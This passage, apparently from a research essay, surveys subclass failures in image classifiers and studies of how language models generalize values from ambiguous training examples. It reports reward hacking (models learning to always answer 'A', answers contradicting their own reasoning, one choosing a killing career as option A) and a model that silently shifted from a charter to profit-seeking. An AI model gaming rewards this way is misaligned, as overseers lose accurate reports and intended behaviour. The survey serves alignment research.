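- For Millikan, the frog's signal means "frog food", because snapping helped the frog only when food was there. By the same reasoning, the network's "cat" means cat, since training favored that answer only when the animal was one. Calling a Dalmatian a cat is then a mistake.
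- Karen Neander holds that the signal means something small, dark and moving. The frog's visual system can't respond to nutritional value, and evolution couldn't select it for a sensitivity it never had. If the network responds only to coat, its "cat" means something like "smooth-haired", and it is right about the Dalmatian.
- Nicholas Agar combines the two into "small, dark, moving food". The network's "cat" would then mean "smooth-haired cat" and its "dog" would mean "curly-haired dog", so neither label is true of a Dalmatian.

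Fodor's own solution depends on which connections would survive if others broke. Foxes trigger the thought of a dog only because dogs do, so breaking the connection with dogs would also break the one with foxes, but breaking the connection with foxes would leave the one with dogs intact. Researchers can try something similar on a network. If disabling its response to coat stops it from classifying poodles as "dog", and disabling its response to body shape changes nothing, the answer depends on coat. Critics of Fodor point out that an electrode might trigger the same brain state whether or not dogs do. An adversarial pattern that makes a classifier answer "dog" through neither coat nor body shape raises the same difficulty.

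An experiment could settle only part of this dispute, as an invented example by Paul Pietroski shows. His creatures, the kimu, enjoy seeing red, so every morning they climb a hill toward the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from predators in the valley. On Millikan's theory, the internal state that sends them uphill means roughly "fewer predators this way". Pietroski thinks it means "red", and proposes planting a red flag among the predators, which the kimu would eagerly approach. The flag separates two things that had always gone together, just as a Dalmatian does. Millikan can accept that the kimu would walk to their deaths and still hold that their state is about predators, because she distinguishes what a state represents from what triggers it. She and Pietroski can therefore agree on everything the kimu will do and disagree only about whether they are making a mistake.

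The designers' intention determines what counts as a mistake for a classifier, but we still need to find which rule predicts its answers. Fodor also raised the problem of properties that always occur together, such as having a heart and having a kidney. The encyclopedia replies that if two properties have different effects, a mechanism can be sensitive to one and not the other, and if they have all the same effects, they are arguably one property. Similarly, if "curly coat" and "fine, irregular texture" give different answers for some possible picture, a researcher can make that picture and test the network on it, perhaps by putting a smooth-haired dog under a fine net. If they never give different answers, it makes no practical difference which one the network follows. There may always be another pair that nobody has thought to test in this way, as there was when "yellow" turned out to be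 closer to "visible in the green channel".

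## Which explanation fits the best-known subclass failures?

Researchers have seldom run both an elicitation test and a coherence test on the same subclass failure. They have usually measured a gap between subclasses and suggested a cause. Most of the evidence for that cause comes from later studies of other networks.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied three medical failures that they expected to have different causes. They report sensitivity and AUC. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a model detects at a chosen threshold. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

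The hip-fracture network from the first section had a sensitivity of 0.900 for subtle fractures and 0.981 overall, which suggests that it was unable to recognize some subtle fractures. Another network sorts X-rays of bones and joints into normal and abnormal. Its AUC was 0.76 for degenerative joint disease and 0.91 overall, and the training labels for that disease were unreliable. A third network, which detects collapsed lungs, had an AUC of 0.94 when the patient had a chest drain and 0.77 otherwise, so it may have partly learned to look for drains.

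All of these subclasses appeared in the data, and degenerative joint disease was the most common of the three kinds of abnormality counted. Any collapsed lungs without drains in training are counterexamples to the rule "a drain means a collapsed lung", so a network that relies on drains does so even though the data distinguished that rule from the correct label. The subclasses' presence also makes other causes possible, such as too few or mislabeled examples.

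Accuracy alone can't separate these causes. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues demonstrated this with CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 small photographs under 20 broad labels, each with five subclasses. Their network gave 90% of mountains the right broad label. This fell to 71% when they removed three quarters of the mountains from training, and to 73% when they instead gave a quarter of the mountains a random wrong label. Accuracy on the broad label fell by only five points each time. Even without these changes, accuracy on a label's worst subclass could be more than 30 points below the label's average.

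### Subtle hip fractures

The natural explanation for the missed hip fractures is that the network was unable to detect them. It detected 98.3% of mildly displaced fractures and nearly all of the more severe ones, so it did poorly only on fractures that were barely visible.

The evidence is thin, though. With 38 subtle fractures, a sensitivity of 0.900 means about four misses, and the AUC for subtle fractures wasn't significantly different from the overall AUC. If the threshold is lowered until half of the normal hips cause false alarms, the network detects 95% of the subtle fractures. So about half of the missed fractures had scored higher than the median normal hip, which means the network had picked up some sign of them.

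Missed cervical fractures (breaks in the neck of the thigh bone) look even less like inability. Sensitivity for these fractures was 0.911 at the original threshold and 1.00 at the lower one.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues propose no rival rule that would explain these errors and report no elicitation test. Retraining the last layer with extra weight on subtle fractures would help settle the question. It would also help to know how many of the missed fractures a radiologist can see on the same X-rays, since training can't make a network detect something the image doesn't show.

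### Hard subclasses and rare ones

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes subclasses that are inherently hard from those that training neglects because they are rare. It defines inherent hardness as the lowest error that any model of the given kind could reach on its worst subclass. Group DRO can fix neglect if the subclass labels are known, so the paper compares it with ordinary training.

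| Worst subclass | Ordinary training | Group DRO with true subclass labels |
|---|---|---|
| Blond men in CelebA | 40.3% | 89.3% |
| Worst digit when 95% of the 8s are missing from training | 93.9% | 96.8% |
| Benign skin lesions that needed a biopsy | AUC 0.875 | AUC 0.875 |

The blond men were a neglected subclass, and the earlier last-layer results on CelebA suggest that the network could already recognize their hair color. As the rival rule, "men are never blond" fits better than "women are blond". It contradicts only about 1% of the training pictures, and following it would cause errors only on blond men. The network followed it incompletely, since it still classified 40% of blond men correctly. The rule can't simply be "women are blond", because non-blond women make up 44% of the training pictures, and a network that called them blond could not have reached an overall accuracy of 95.7%.

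The digit task was to classify each digit as below 5 or not, and there is no obvious rival rule the network could have learned instead. It probably just had too few 8s to learn from. Group DRO retrains the whole network, so its success doesn't show that the original network had an ability it wasn't using.

The skin lesions look inherently hard to classify. Doctors had also needed a biopsy to diagnose them, and even the true subclass labels didn't help the network. However, one training method's failure doesn't prove that no method could succeed. The network may also have learned a shortcut, because 48% of the benign pictures contained a brightly colored patch, which made them very easy to classify. A researcher could test whether the network treats a patch as a sign of a benign lesion by adding patches to pictures of malignant ones.

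Sohoni and colleagues also propose GEORGE, a method for when the subclass labels are unknown. It groups pictures by the network's features and treats the groups as subclasses. They argue that if two subclasses looked the same in those features, the network would have to perform equally well on both, so a gap in accuracy shows that the features separate the subclasses to some degree. That falls short of evidence that the network can classify both subclasses correctly, because features that separate biopsied benign lesions from other benign lesions may not separate them from malignant ones.

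### When the labels are wrong

The labels for the bone and joint X-rays came from radiologists' routine work. A specialist who reviewed them found that only 60% of the cases with degenerative joint disease had been labeled "abnormal". Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave out findings that don't matter much for the patient.

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, tested the effect of wrong labels in isolation. They labeled 50,000 small photographs as "animal" or "object", but gave 30% of the cats the label "object". They trained a network until it matched every training label, including the wrong ones. On new pictures, the network classified roughly 30% of cats as objects, and its classification of other animals was largely unaffected, although no training label had identified which animals were cats.

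A classifier that minimized its expected errors would instead call every cat an animal, because 70% of the training cats had that label. Nakkiran and Bansal varied the share of wrong labels in a similar experiment, and the network's error rate stayed close to that share rather than jumping at 50%. They suspect that the network classifies a new picture based on similar training pictures. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example behaves this way.

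The network could repeat the mistake on cats only because it could tell cats from other animals. The effect disappeared with a simpler network that could not distinguish cats from dogs even with the right labels. It also disappeared when training stopped early, before the network had fitted the wrong labels. So this kind of failure is evidence that the network can recognize the subclass, and it isn't really misgeneralization of either kind, since the network generalized the labels it was given.

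If the joint X-rays followed the same pattern, the network would call about 40% of the degenerative joints normal. The published figures can't confirm this because they use a different threshold. Radiologists are also unlikely to omit disease at random. If they mostly omit mild cases, the network may have learned a consistent rule, such as calling a joint abnormal only if the disease is severe enough to report.

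Label error may not explain the whole gap either. Metal implants were rarer than fractures and had less accurate labels, yet the network did best on them, with an AUC of 0.98. Early joint disease is harder to see on an X-ray than metal, so part of the gap may come from the network's inability to detect it. Retraining the network with corrected labels would show how much of the gap comes from each cause.

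### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

A chest drain is a tube that lets out the air around a collapsed lung. Patients who have one are already being treated, so those without one most need a diagnosis. In Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found a smaller gap in the same direction, an AUC of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without.

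These gaps don't establish that the network learned a rival rule. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues got the idea from the network's errors, and they acknowledge that the cases without drains may simply be harder, because small untreated collapses are subtle and radiologists commonly miss them.

Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, came much closer to a coherence test. They collected 3,062 X-rays of patients lying down and recorded the size of any lung collapse and whether a tube was present. Because 293 of the X-rays showed a tube but no collapsed lung, they could compare all four combinations of tube and collapse.

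One of their prototypes, trained on the same public collection as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' network, had an AUC of 0.767 for collapsed lungs with tubes and 0.601 for those without. It could not distinguish collapsed lungs without tubes from uncollapsed lungs with tubes, whatever the size of the collapse. Size doesn't explain the gap, because among patients with one collapsed lung, 40% of the collapses with tubes and 41% of those without were smaller than 1 cm. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* found that CheXNet, the design that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had audited, also did poorly on collapses of every size when there was no tube.

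But the prototype didn't rely on tubes alone. If it had, it would have scored nearly every uncollapsed lung with a tube above every collapsed lung without one, and its AUC would have been near 0. A complete loss of discrimination means an AUC of about 0.5, so its evidence from the lung and from the tube roughly canceled out.

These comparisons are between different patients, who may also differ in other ways. *RadEdit* (2023) describes a cleaner method, editing an X-ray to remove the collapse while leaving the drain in place. An earlier editing tool sometimes also removed the drain, which would have spoiled the comparison.

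In the first elicitation test, Izmailov and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network for detecting collapsed lungs, and its AUC on the worse of the two groups rose only from 0.688 to 0.716. This is weak evidence of inability, because the drain was still informative in the retraining pictures. As far as they knew, their data contained no patients who had a drain but no collapsed lung, so they couldn't balance the pictures to remove that cue and retrained on all of them instead.

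Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, tested this more directly by training a network on data in which 75% of the collapsed lungs had a drain and 75% of the other lungs didn't. On new cases that fit this pattern, the network had an AUC of 0.995. On cases that broke it, the AUC was 0.23, so the network usually scored a patient with a drain but no collapse higher than one with a collapse but no drain.

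They then adjusted the scores separately for patients with and without drains, as if collapsed lungs were equally common in both groups. None of the network's weights changed. Afterwards the AUC was 0.73 both on cases that fit the pattern and on cases that broke it.

This adjustment could hardly have taught the network to recognize a collapsed lung. If the network's scores had depended only on the drain, patients with drains would have had the same distribution of scores whether or not their lung had collapsed, and so would patients without drains. The two AUCs would then have added up to 1, because one would have measured how often patients with drains outscored those without, and the other the reverse. Adjusting the two groups separately could not have changed that total. The actual total after adjustment was 0.73 + 0.73 = 1.46, so the scores must have contained other information about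 the disease.

Kina and Petersen conclude that the features needed for diagnosis were still in the network and that its final layers were the main problem. Last-layer retraining did worse than their adjustment, scoring 0.56 against 0.73 on a measure that combines the two AUCs, which is another reason not to conclude much from Izmailov and colleagues' small gain. But a score of 0.73 is far from good, and it comes from only 100 test pictures. The other information might include further traces of treatment, rather than signs of the collapse itself.

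Some inability probably remains, mainly for small collapses. Rueckel and colleagues trained a later prototype with the lung's edge outlined in every image of a collapse. Its AUC was 0.892 with tubes and 0.831 without, and a tube no longer significantly affected detection of collapses over 1 cm. The remaining gap may be partly because the training set left out collapses too small to outline. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* also found limited sensitivity to small collapses and good sensitivity to large ones.

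### A system without the gap

Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a commercial system trained to detect 124 findings on chest X-rays. Its AUC for ordinary collapsed lungs was 0.981 overall and 0.986 among patients without drains. It also did equally well among patients without drains on tension pneumothorax, a more dangerous form in which trapped air pushes the heart and other organs to one side.

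This is strong evidence of ability, because the researchers removed everyone with a drain from both the positive and the negative cases, so no drain could have helped the system. The result doesn't rule out that drains sometimes mislead it, since the researchers didn't separately report its false alarm rate for patients with a drain but no collapse.

Seah and colleagues credit the detailed labels, which included chest drains as a separate finding. They point out that the largest drop, to 0.968, was in patients who weren't upright, the only group they tested that had no label in training. But collapsed lungs are also harder to see in those patients. Labeling drains also doesn't remove their association with collapsed lungs, so a network that recognizes drains separately could still use them as evidence of a collapse.

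The data may have made drains less useful as a shortcut. Of the 280 test cases with a drain, at most 111 had a collapsed lung. The training data came from the same population, so they may also have included many cases with a drain but no collapsed lung. The system was also so accurate overall that there was little room for a gap, and it might still use shortcuts for harder findings, as the researchers acknowledge. Isolating the effect of the labels would require training the same network on the same images with and without the drain label. The company that sells the system funded the study and employed most of the authors.

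### Verdicts

The table below also includes the Waterbirds experiment without mismatched backgrounds and the BREEDS task Living-17, both from earlier sections. These are the only two cases in which the subclass was completely absent from the task's training set. "Rival rule" means there is evidence both of the ability and of a rule that predicts the errors.

| Case | Observation | Evidence of ability | Evidence of a rival rule | Verdict |
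|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle hip fractures | Sensitivity 0.900, against 0.981 overall | Indirect: 95% detected at a much lower threshold | None | Probably inability |
| Degenerative joint disease | AUC 0.76, against 0.91 overall | Not tested | None, but 40% of cases had the wrong label | Probably label error, perhaps with some inability |
| Collapsed lungs without drains | AUC 0.77, against 0.94 with drains | In a similar network, adjusting the scores raised AUC from 0.23 to 0.73 | In similar networks, tubes raised scores whatever the size of the collapse | Mostly a rival rule, with some inability on small collapses |
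| Collapsed lungs, system trained on 124 findings | AUC 0.986 without drains, against 0.981 overall | Strong: it did well when no drain was present | False alarms caused by drains not reported separately | No failure found |
| Biopsied benign skin lesions | AUC 0.875, against 0.957 overall | None: true subclass labels didn't help | A colored patch is a possible shortcut | Undecided, leaning toward inability |
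| Blond men in CelebA | 40.3% correct | Strong: last-layer retraining restored most of the accuracy | Errors fit "men are never blond", though incompletely | Rival rule |
| Digits with few 8s in training | Worst digit 93.9% correct | Not tested in the original network | None | Probably inability from lack of examples |
| Cats with 30% wrong labels | About 30% called objects | Strong: the errors were confined to cats | None needed: the error rate matched the labels | Label error |
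| Birds on unfamiliar backgrounds | 38.4% correct in the worst group | Strong: 94% correct on plain gray | Errors followed the background | Rival rule |
| New subclasses in Living-17 | 58% correct, against 92% on familiar ones | Partial: extensive last-layer retraining recovered 81% of the gap | Texture suspected, but not tested as a rule | Undecided |

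## What happens when language models learn a value from ambiguous examples?

A language model can learn a preference from ambiguous examples, much as a classifier can learn a label from them. If a user always chooses an assistant that is both careful and formal, a model predicting the next choice may rely on either property. Several research teams have deliberately built this ambiguity into their examples and then tested models on cases where one property appears without the other. In these experiments, a "value" is a rule for choosing between options.

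*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) studied an early version of this question in GPT-3 models. The prompt contained labeled examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. The models had clear preferences between features, and relied on a text's sentiment much more than on shallow features such as punctuation. Instructions and meaningful label names could shift a preference, but strong preferences were hard to overcome.

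### Avoiding harm or reporting often

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used the same design with moral values, and this time the models' predictions usually followed the superficial feature rather than the value. In one prompt, a user chooses repeatedly between two AI assistants for legal work. The user always picks the one that avoids harm and reports often over the one that corrects past errors and reports only when necessary. The test question swaps the reporting styles, so that the assistant that avoids harm reports only when necessary and the one that corrects past errors reports often. The model has to predict which one the user would choose.

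The benchmark covers eleven values, including justice, fidelity and tradition, and 20 pairs of surface features that human raters had judged to be shallow. Its main measure is the deep value generalization rate:

rate = test questions on which the model picks the option with the user's usual value / all test questions answered

A model that always follows the value scores 1, and one that always follows the surface feature scores 0. Guessing between the two options gives 0.5. Nine models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 0.30 over about 105,000 answers, so they followed the surface feature 70% of the time. All nine scored below chance, from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

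A model that learned nothing from the examples would score about 0.5, so a score of 0.30 is evidence that the models were loosely following the rival rule. This tendency varied by value. When the user's value was tradition, they scored 0.51 and as a group favored neither rule.

Longer prompts didn't help. The rate was 0.31 with the fewest examples and 0.30 with 20 or 40, as expected if every additional example fits both rules. Larger models did no better. The smaller model had the higher rate in three of five comparisons between models from the same family, and the average difference was 0.07. Llama 3 scored 0.37 with 8 billion parameters and 0.24 with 70 billion, but Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.40 and its smaller version 0.34. All of these models are far behind those of late 2026, so the size comparison is weak evidence of how current models would score.

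The models could apply a value when someone named it. Ashkinaze and colleagues told them which of two values a user preferred, without mentioning surface features, and asked which option the user would choose. The models picked the option with that value 95.3% of the time, compared with 91% for people. In a second check, the models matched options to descriptions with 98.7% accuracy, but the descriptions included the surface feature, so a model could have succeeded without recognizing the value.

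The main task also requires working out the value from the user's choices, and the evidence suggests that the models can't do this well. When the researchers told the models to go by the user's underlying values and not by shallow preferences, the rate rose only to 0.33. If the models had identified the value but given it too little weight, this instruction should have raised the rate much more. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the rate to 0.25. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the models struggle to infer which value lies behind a pattern of choices. Adding a few examples to the prompt in which the value and the surface feature favor different choices would test this. If the rate then rose sharply, that would show the models can infer the value.

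It's also debatable whether following the surface feature is a mistake. As with the yellow gem and the red line, it counts as an error only because the designers intended the other choice. A user who has chosen frequent reports 40 times may simply like frequent reports. The researchers concede that predicting the value-based choice isn't always reasonable, and their human studies checked the materials but didn't have people do the main task.

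### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

The models in the Deep Value Benchmark only read examples in a prompt, so their weights never changed. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when models are trained on ambiguous examples. They made two models from the base version of Llama 3.1-8B, which had only been pretrained.

Each model first trained on synthetic documents about a "Model Spec", a text that describes how a model should behave. One spec explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability, and the other by a liking for American things. Both models then trained on the same chat transcripts, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Cream cheese is cheaper and more American than Brie, so the transcripts fit either value. They would also fit a model whose preferences were only about cheese.

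The researchers then asked about topics unrelated to cheese. The model with the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transportation and fashion. The model with the pro-America documents endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

The two models learned different values, which is strong evidence that the transcripts did not determine the value. Both models had the same starting weights and the same fine-tuning, so the earlier documents must account for the systematic difference between them. When copies of a classifier disagree because of their random seeds, nobody can predict which copy will behave which way. Here the researchers chose the direction for each model in advance, and the results matched that choice on average over four training runs.

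The researchers also tested models trained on the documents and on general instructions, but not on the cheese transcripts. These models showed the values less strongly, so the transcripts did have an effect. They apparently strengthened whichever value the documents had used to explain them.

The base model could learn either value, since it learned each of them in turn. This doesn't show whether the finished affordability model could still tell which of two paintings is more American, although it would be easy to ask it. Neither model made a mistake by its own spec. But a developer who wanted affordability and happened to get the second model would have a case of goal misgeneralization, even though nothing in any of the transcripts was wrong.

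### Following the charter or making a profit

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) ran a similar experiment with larger models and then looked for conditions that would make the effect fail. The models act as dispatchers who must choose one of five ships for a trading run. They could maximize profit by taking the cheapest crew, or they could follow a seven-clause charter, which the researchers invented so that no model could know it from pretraining.

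In the main test, they trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of documents about dispatchers who followed one of the two rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both rules led to the same choice of ship. In new cases where the rules led to different choices, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on the profit documents maximized profit 92% of the time.

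The researchers then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with cases that contradicted the documents. After this change, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In the opposite experiment, the profit model's rate of maximizing profit fell from 92% to 46%.

Baines and colleagues find it surprising that so few examples can undo so much earlier training. But the 164 cases resolve the ambiguity, which makes the result less surprising. With them included, "maximize profit" agrees with every fine-tuning example and "follow the charter" does not. Exceptions don't always have this much influence, though. The Waterbirds networks relied on the background even though 5% of their training examples were counterexamples.

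Whether the result is goal misgeneralization depends on what the developers wanted. If they wanted the model to follow the charter, the 164 examples are label errors, and the result isn't goal misgeneralization.

In ordinary conversation, the model knew the charter's clauses as well as the version without the 164 examples did, and it said about as often that it preferred following rules to making a profit. A developer who only talked to the two models would therefore not have noticed that one of them had switched to profit. These conversations are only indirect evidence that the model could apply the clauses, because answering questions about a rule isn't the same as applying it to five ships and a trade route.

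Better evidence of ability comes from a reinforcement learning version with no contradictory examples. A different model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, was given the charter documents and then rewarded on dispatch tasks where both rules gave the same answer. When the researchers let it write out its reasoning, it often used the charter to narrow down the ships, sometimes quoting phrases that appeared only in the documents, but then chose the profitable ship. In those cases it could evidently identify which considerations the charter made relevant and had begun to apply them. This is close to goal misgeneralization in Shah and colleagues' sense, at least if the designers wanted the charter followed.

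The training method also affected which rule the models followed. After ordinary fine-tuning on ambiguous examples without written reasoning, the charter-trained Gemma model followed the charter 34% more than a control model that had read unrelated documents. After reinforcement learning on the ambiguous task, the difference was only 8%, and both models mostly chose profit.

Another experiment with the charter is a direct analogue of an unseen subclass. Every fine-tuning example followed the charter, but the examples demonstrated only five of its seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses 53% of the time if it had read the charter documents and 19% if it had not. For Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37% and 26%. The examples fit "follow these five clauses" as well as they fit "follow the charter", and reading about all seven clauses made the models follow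 the other two more often, but not consistently.

### When the right answer is always A

The reasoning a model writes before its answer can show an ability that the answer alone does not. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, used this to study a much cruder ambiguity. They turned 1,266 school-level math problems into multiple-choice questions with four options and always made A the correct answer. They then used reinforcement learning to train ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on these questions. The reward depended on the final letter and the format, not on the reasoning, so a model earned the same reward whether it solved the problem or simply picked A.

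The test had 135 new problems, each with the correct answer in a random position. A model that always answers A should get about 25% right.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Answers that were A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Correct option shuffled | about 67% | about 33% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Correct option always A | about 26% | about 99% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Correct option shuffled | 82% | 26% |
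| Llama 3.1-8B | Correct option always A | 31% | 94% |

These two models clearly learned the rule "pick A". Other models learned it only partly, and the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly went on solving the problems, even though "pick A" would have earned the same reward. Something other than the reward must have determined which rule each model followed, as with the Transformers that labeled strings of brackets.

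"Pick A" also predicted answers to questions very different from the training problems. On 50 exam questions from other subjects, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time after the biased training, compared with 27% after training with shuffled answers. The researchers also asked it to choose between a career of killing people for money and one of honest work. It chose killing in 84% of 50 attempts when that was option A, and never when that was option B. Before training, it had chosen killing in at most 4% of attempts. A model that had come to favor the harmful career would have chosen it in both positions. If killing had always been option A, the model's preference for that letter would have looked like an alarming change in its values. Most of the larger models hardly ever chose the harmful option.

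Mishra and colleagues tested whether the models could still do the math by counting answers in which the reasoning was right but the chosen letter was wrong. On a problem about how much more an $11 juice box costs than a $9 one, Qwen2.5-3B worked out a difference of $2, which was option D, but answered A.

How common this was depends on the measure. A strict check for the correct number at the end of the reasoning counted 29% of all answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19% from Qwen2.5-3B. Another language model, judging the reasoning, counted 43% and 66%. The judge probably overcounted at times, since it also counted 11% and 6% for the models trained with shuffled answers, where the strict check found almost none.

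If Qwen2.5-1.5B could still solve the 67% of problems that it solves after unbiased training, but always answered A, some of its answers would combine correct reasoning with the wrong letter. The correct option is not A three quarters of the time, so this should happen in 0.67 × 0.75, or about 50%, of its answers. The observed 29% to 43% suggests that much of the ability survived, though perhaps not all of it. For Llama 3.1-8B, the same rough calculation predicts about 61%, but the two measures gave only 16% and 29%. Either that model lost more of its ability, or it had stopped writing out reasoning that it no longer needed to earn the reward.

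The researchers then trained the biased models for 200 more steps with shuffled answers. Qwen2.5-3B almost completely stopped contradicting its own reasoning. Other models recovered less fully, and two of the three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects. The quick recoveries fit the idea that the models already had the ability, but 200 steps of training on math problems could also have taught them some math.

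### Right knowledge, wrong response

Deployed models make similar mistakes that no one planned. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13. It replied that this was incorrect and the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The model had the right sum, but something in the wording of the question had apparently triggered a habit of contradicting the user.

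Murray and colleagues attribute such failures to the way developers assemble training data. Each batch of examples demonstrates one behavior, such as correcting a false claim or writing code, but seldom shows where that behavior should stop. If the batch also has a distinctive style, the model may learn to respond to the style. The researchers traced many failures of Tülu 3, a model with public training data, to such patterns. They found their cases by automated search, so the cases don't show how often ordinary users encounter the problem. But the failures typically recurred in tens of percent of responses when the researchers rephrased the prompts, so they didn't depend on one exact wording.

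The arithmetic reply leaves no doubt that the model has the ability, but nobody can say exactly which feature of the question triggered the contradiction. In the Deep Value Benchmark, by contrast, the rival rule is known, but it is unclear whether the models have the ability.

### The same questions under two labels

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) removed the doubt about ability by using the same questions in training and testing conditions. They put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of multiple-choice science questions, then fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers questions marked A and refuses those marked B, and "Bob" does the opposite. After this stage, the model responded as each character about half the time.

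The researchers next trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions marked A only, rewarding correct answers. The model came to respond as Alice every time. Its accuracy on questions marked A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the 65% Gemma scored before any of this training, while its accuracy on questions marked B fell from 40% to zero. The questions under the two labels were the same, so the model can't have lost the knowledge needed to answer those marked B while keeping it for those marked A. Training on questions marked B had the opposite effect.

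The separation is clean because the researchers taught the model both characters beforehand. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of failure is possible, but not how often it arises on its own.

Their mathematical model of the process also suggests why an early leaning can decide the outcome of ambiguous training. Treat the language model as a mixture of fixed policies, where policy i has weight wᵢ and earns average reward rᵢ. Each weight depends on an underlying score, and training changes that score at the rate

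wᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward of the whole mixture. Suppose three policies have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first two fit the training tasks perfectly and earn 1, and the third earns 0, so r̄ is 0.8. The first policy's score then rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the second's at 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, while the third's falls at 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The first policy pulls further ahead of the second for as long as the third has any weight, although the reward never distinguishes between them. Real training also changes the policies themselves, which this model leaves out. But it offers one possible reason why documents read beforehand can settle what ambiguous examples leave open.

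### Predicting how one value affects others

Developers would like to know before training how a value will generalize. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested how well anyone can predict this. They trained four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time and measured how far each model's behavior shifted on other values. They took the 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models and tested the models on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions.

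If a is how strongly a model's actions favored some other value before training, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a′ is the same measure afterwards, the effect on that value is

The normalized change is (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the model favors it more than before, and (a′ − a) / a if the model favors it less.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives a score of 0.5, because training closed half of the remaining gap, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5. This experiment measures how far training on one value spreads to others. Unlike the other experiments, it didn't set two values against each other in the training data. We can't tell from a low score on another value whether the model could have acted on that value.

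The researchers tried to predict these effects from how similar two values are. Similarity between the values' written descriptions was almost useless, with a rank correlation of 0.05 between predicted and actual effects. Measuring similarity inside the model worked much better. One such method represents a value as the average difference between the model's activations on responses that support it and on responses that oppose it. The best methods of this kind reached 0.45. No similarity measure could have exceeded about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, whereas training on honesty may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty.

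A correlation of 0.45 is useful for comparing many values, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained, so predictions about a particular pair would often be wrong. The near-zero result for descriptions suggests that two values that sound alike to a person may have quite different effects in training, so names for rival rules can mislead. Similarly, the maze agents' preference for "yellow" turned out to depend on the green channel. Liu and colleagues also compared which values were close together in different models and found an average correlation of 0.84, so the models resembled one another more than they resembled the descriptions.

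## Which subclass failures tell us how values will generalize?

Most of the well-documented subclass failures involve birds, X-rays or hair color. An AI system that acts for people will also have to extend values, such as respect for a person's decisions, to situations its training didn't cover. A subclass failure is good evidence about how it will do that if four conditions hold:

1. The model can recognize the subclass.
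2. The training examples left the subclass's label open.
3. The errors follow a rival rule.
4. What people want or judge settles the right label, not a further fact about the object.

Suppose developers train a care robot to respect people's decisions, using only examples with competent adults. When an adult refuses a pill, the robot puts it away. Then the robot meets a five-year-old who refuses an antibiotic. Both "respect anyone's refusal" and "respect a refusal from someone who understands the consequences" fit every training example, but under the first rule the child goes untreated. If the robot can tell that she is a child and consistently puts the antibiotic away, its failure meets all four conditions, and it has extended a value in a way that nearly everyone would reject.

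A system may have learned about people only from examples of adults and then encounter a child. Stuart Armstrong, a co-founder of the company Aligned AI, has worked on this kind of problem for years under the name "concept extrapolation". *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, defines it as taking a concept, feature or goal from a narrow context and extending it safely to a more general one.

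Franklin and colleagues' main example is death. Before the 20th century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because the other signs of death always came with it. A police system trained on that definition would now arrest heart-transplant surgeons. Medicine has since moved to brain death, and if doctors ever learn to rebuild brains, the definition will have to change again. Franklin and colleagues hold that every human concept outside mathematics refers to a bundle of correlated features, and in any of these concepts the features can stop occurring together. A good extrapolation then keeps as much of the old meaning as possible.

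### What goes wrong without each condition

Without the first condition, every failure of perception would count as a bad value. If the robot's camera can't distinguish a child from a short adult, the robot will put the pill away under either rule, and a better camera would fix the mistake. Missing a subtle hip fracture is probably this kind of failure.

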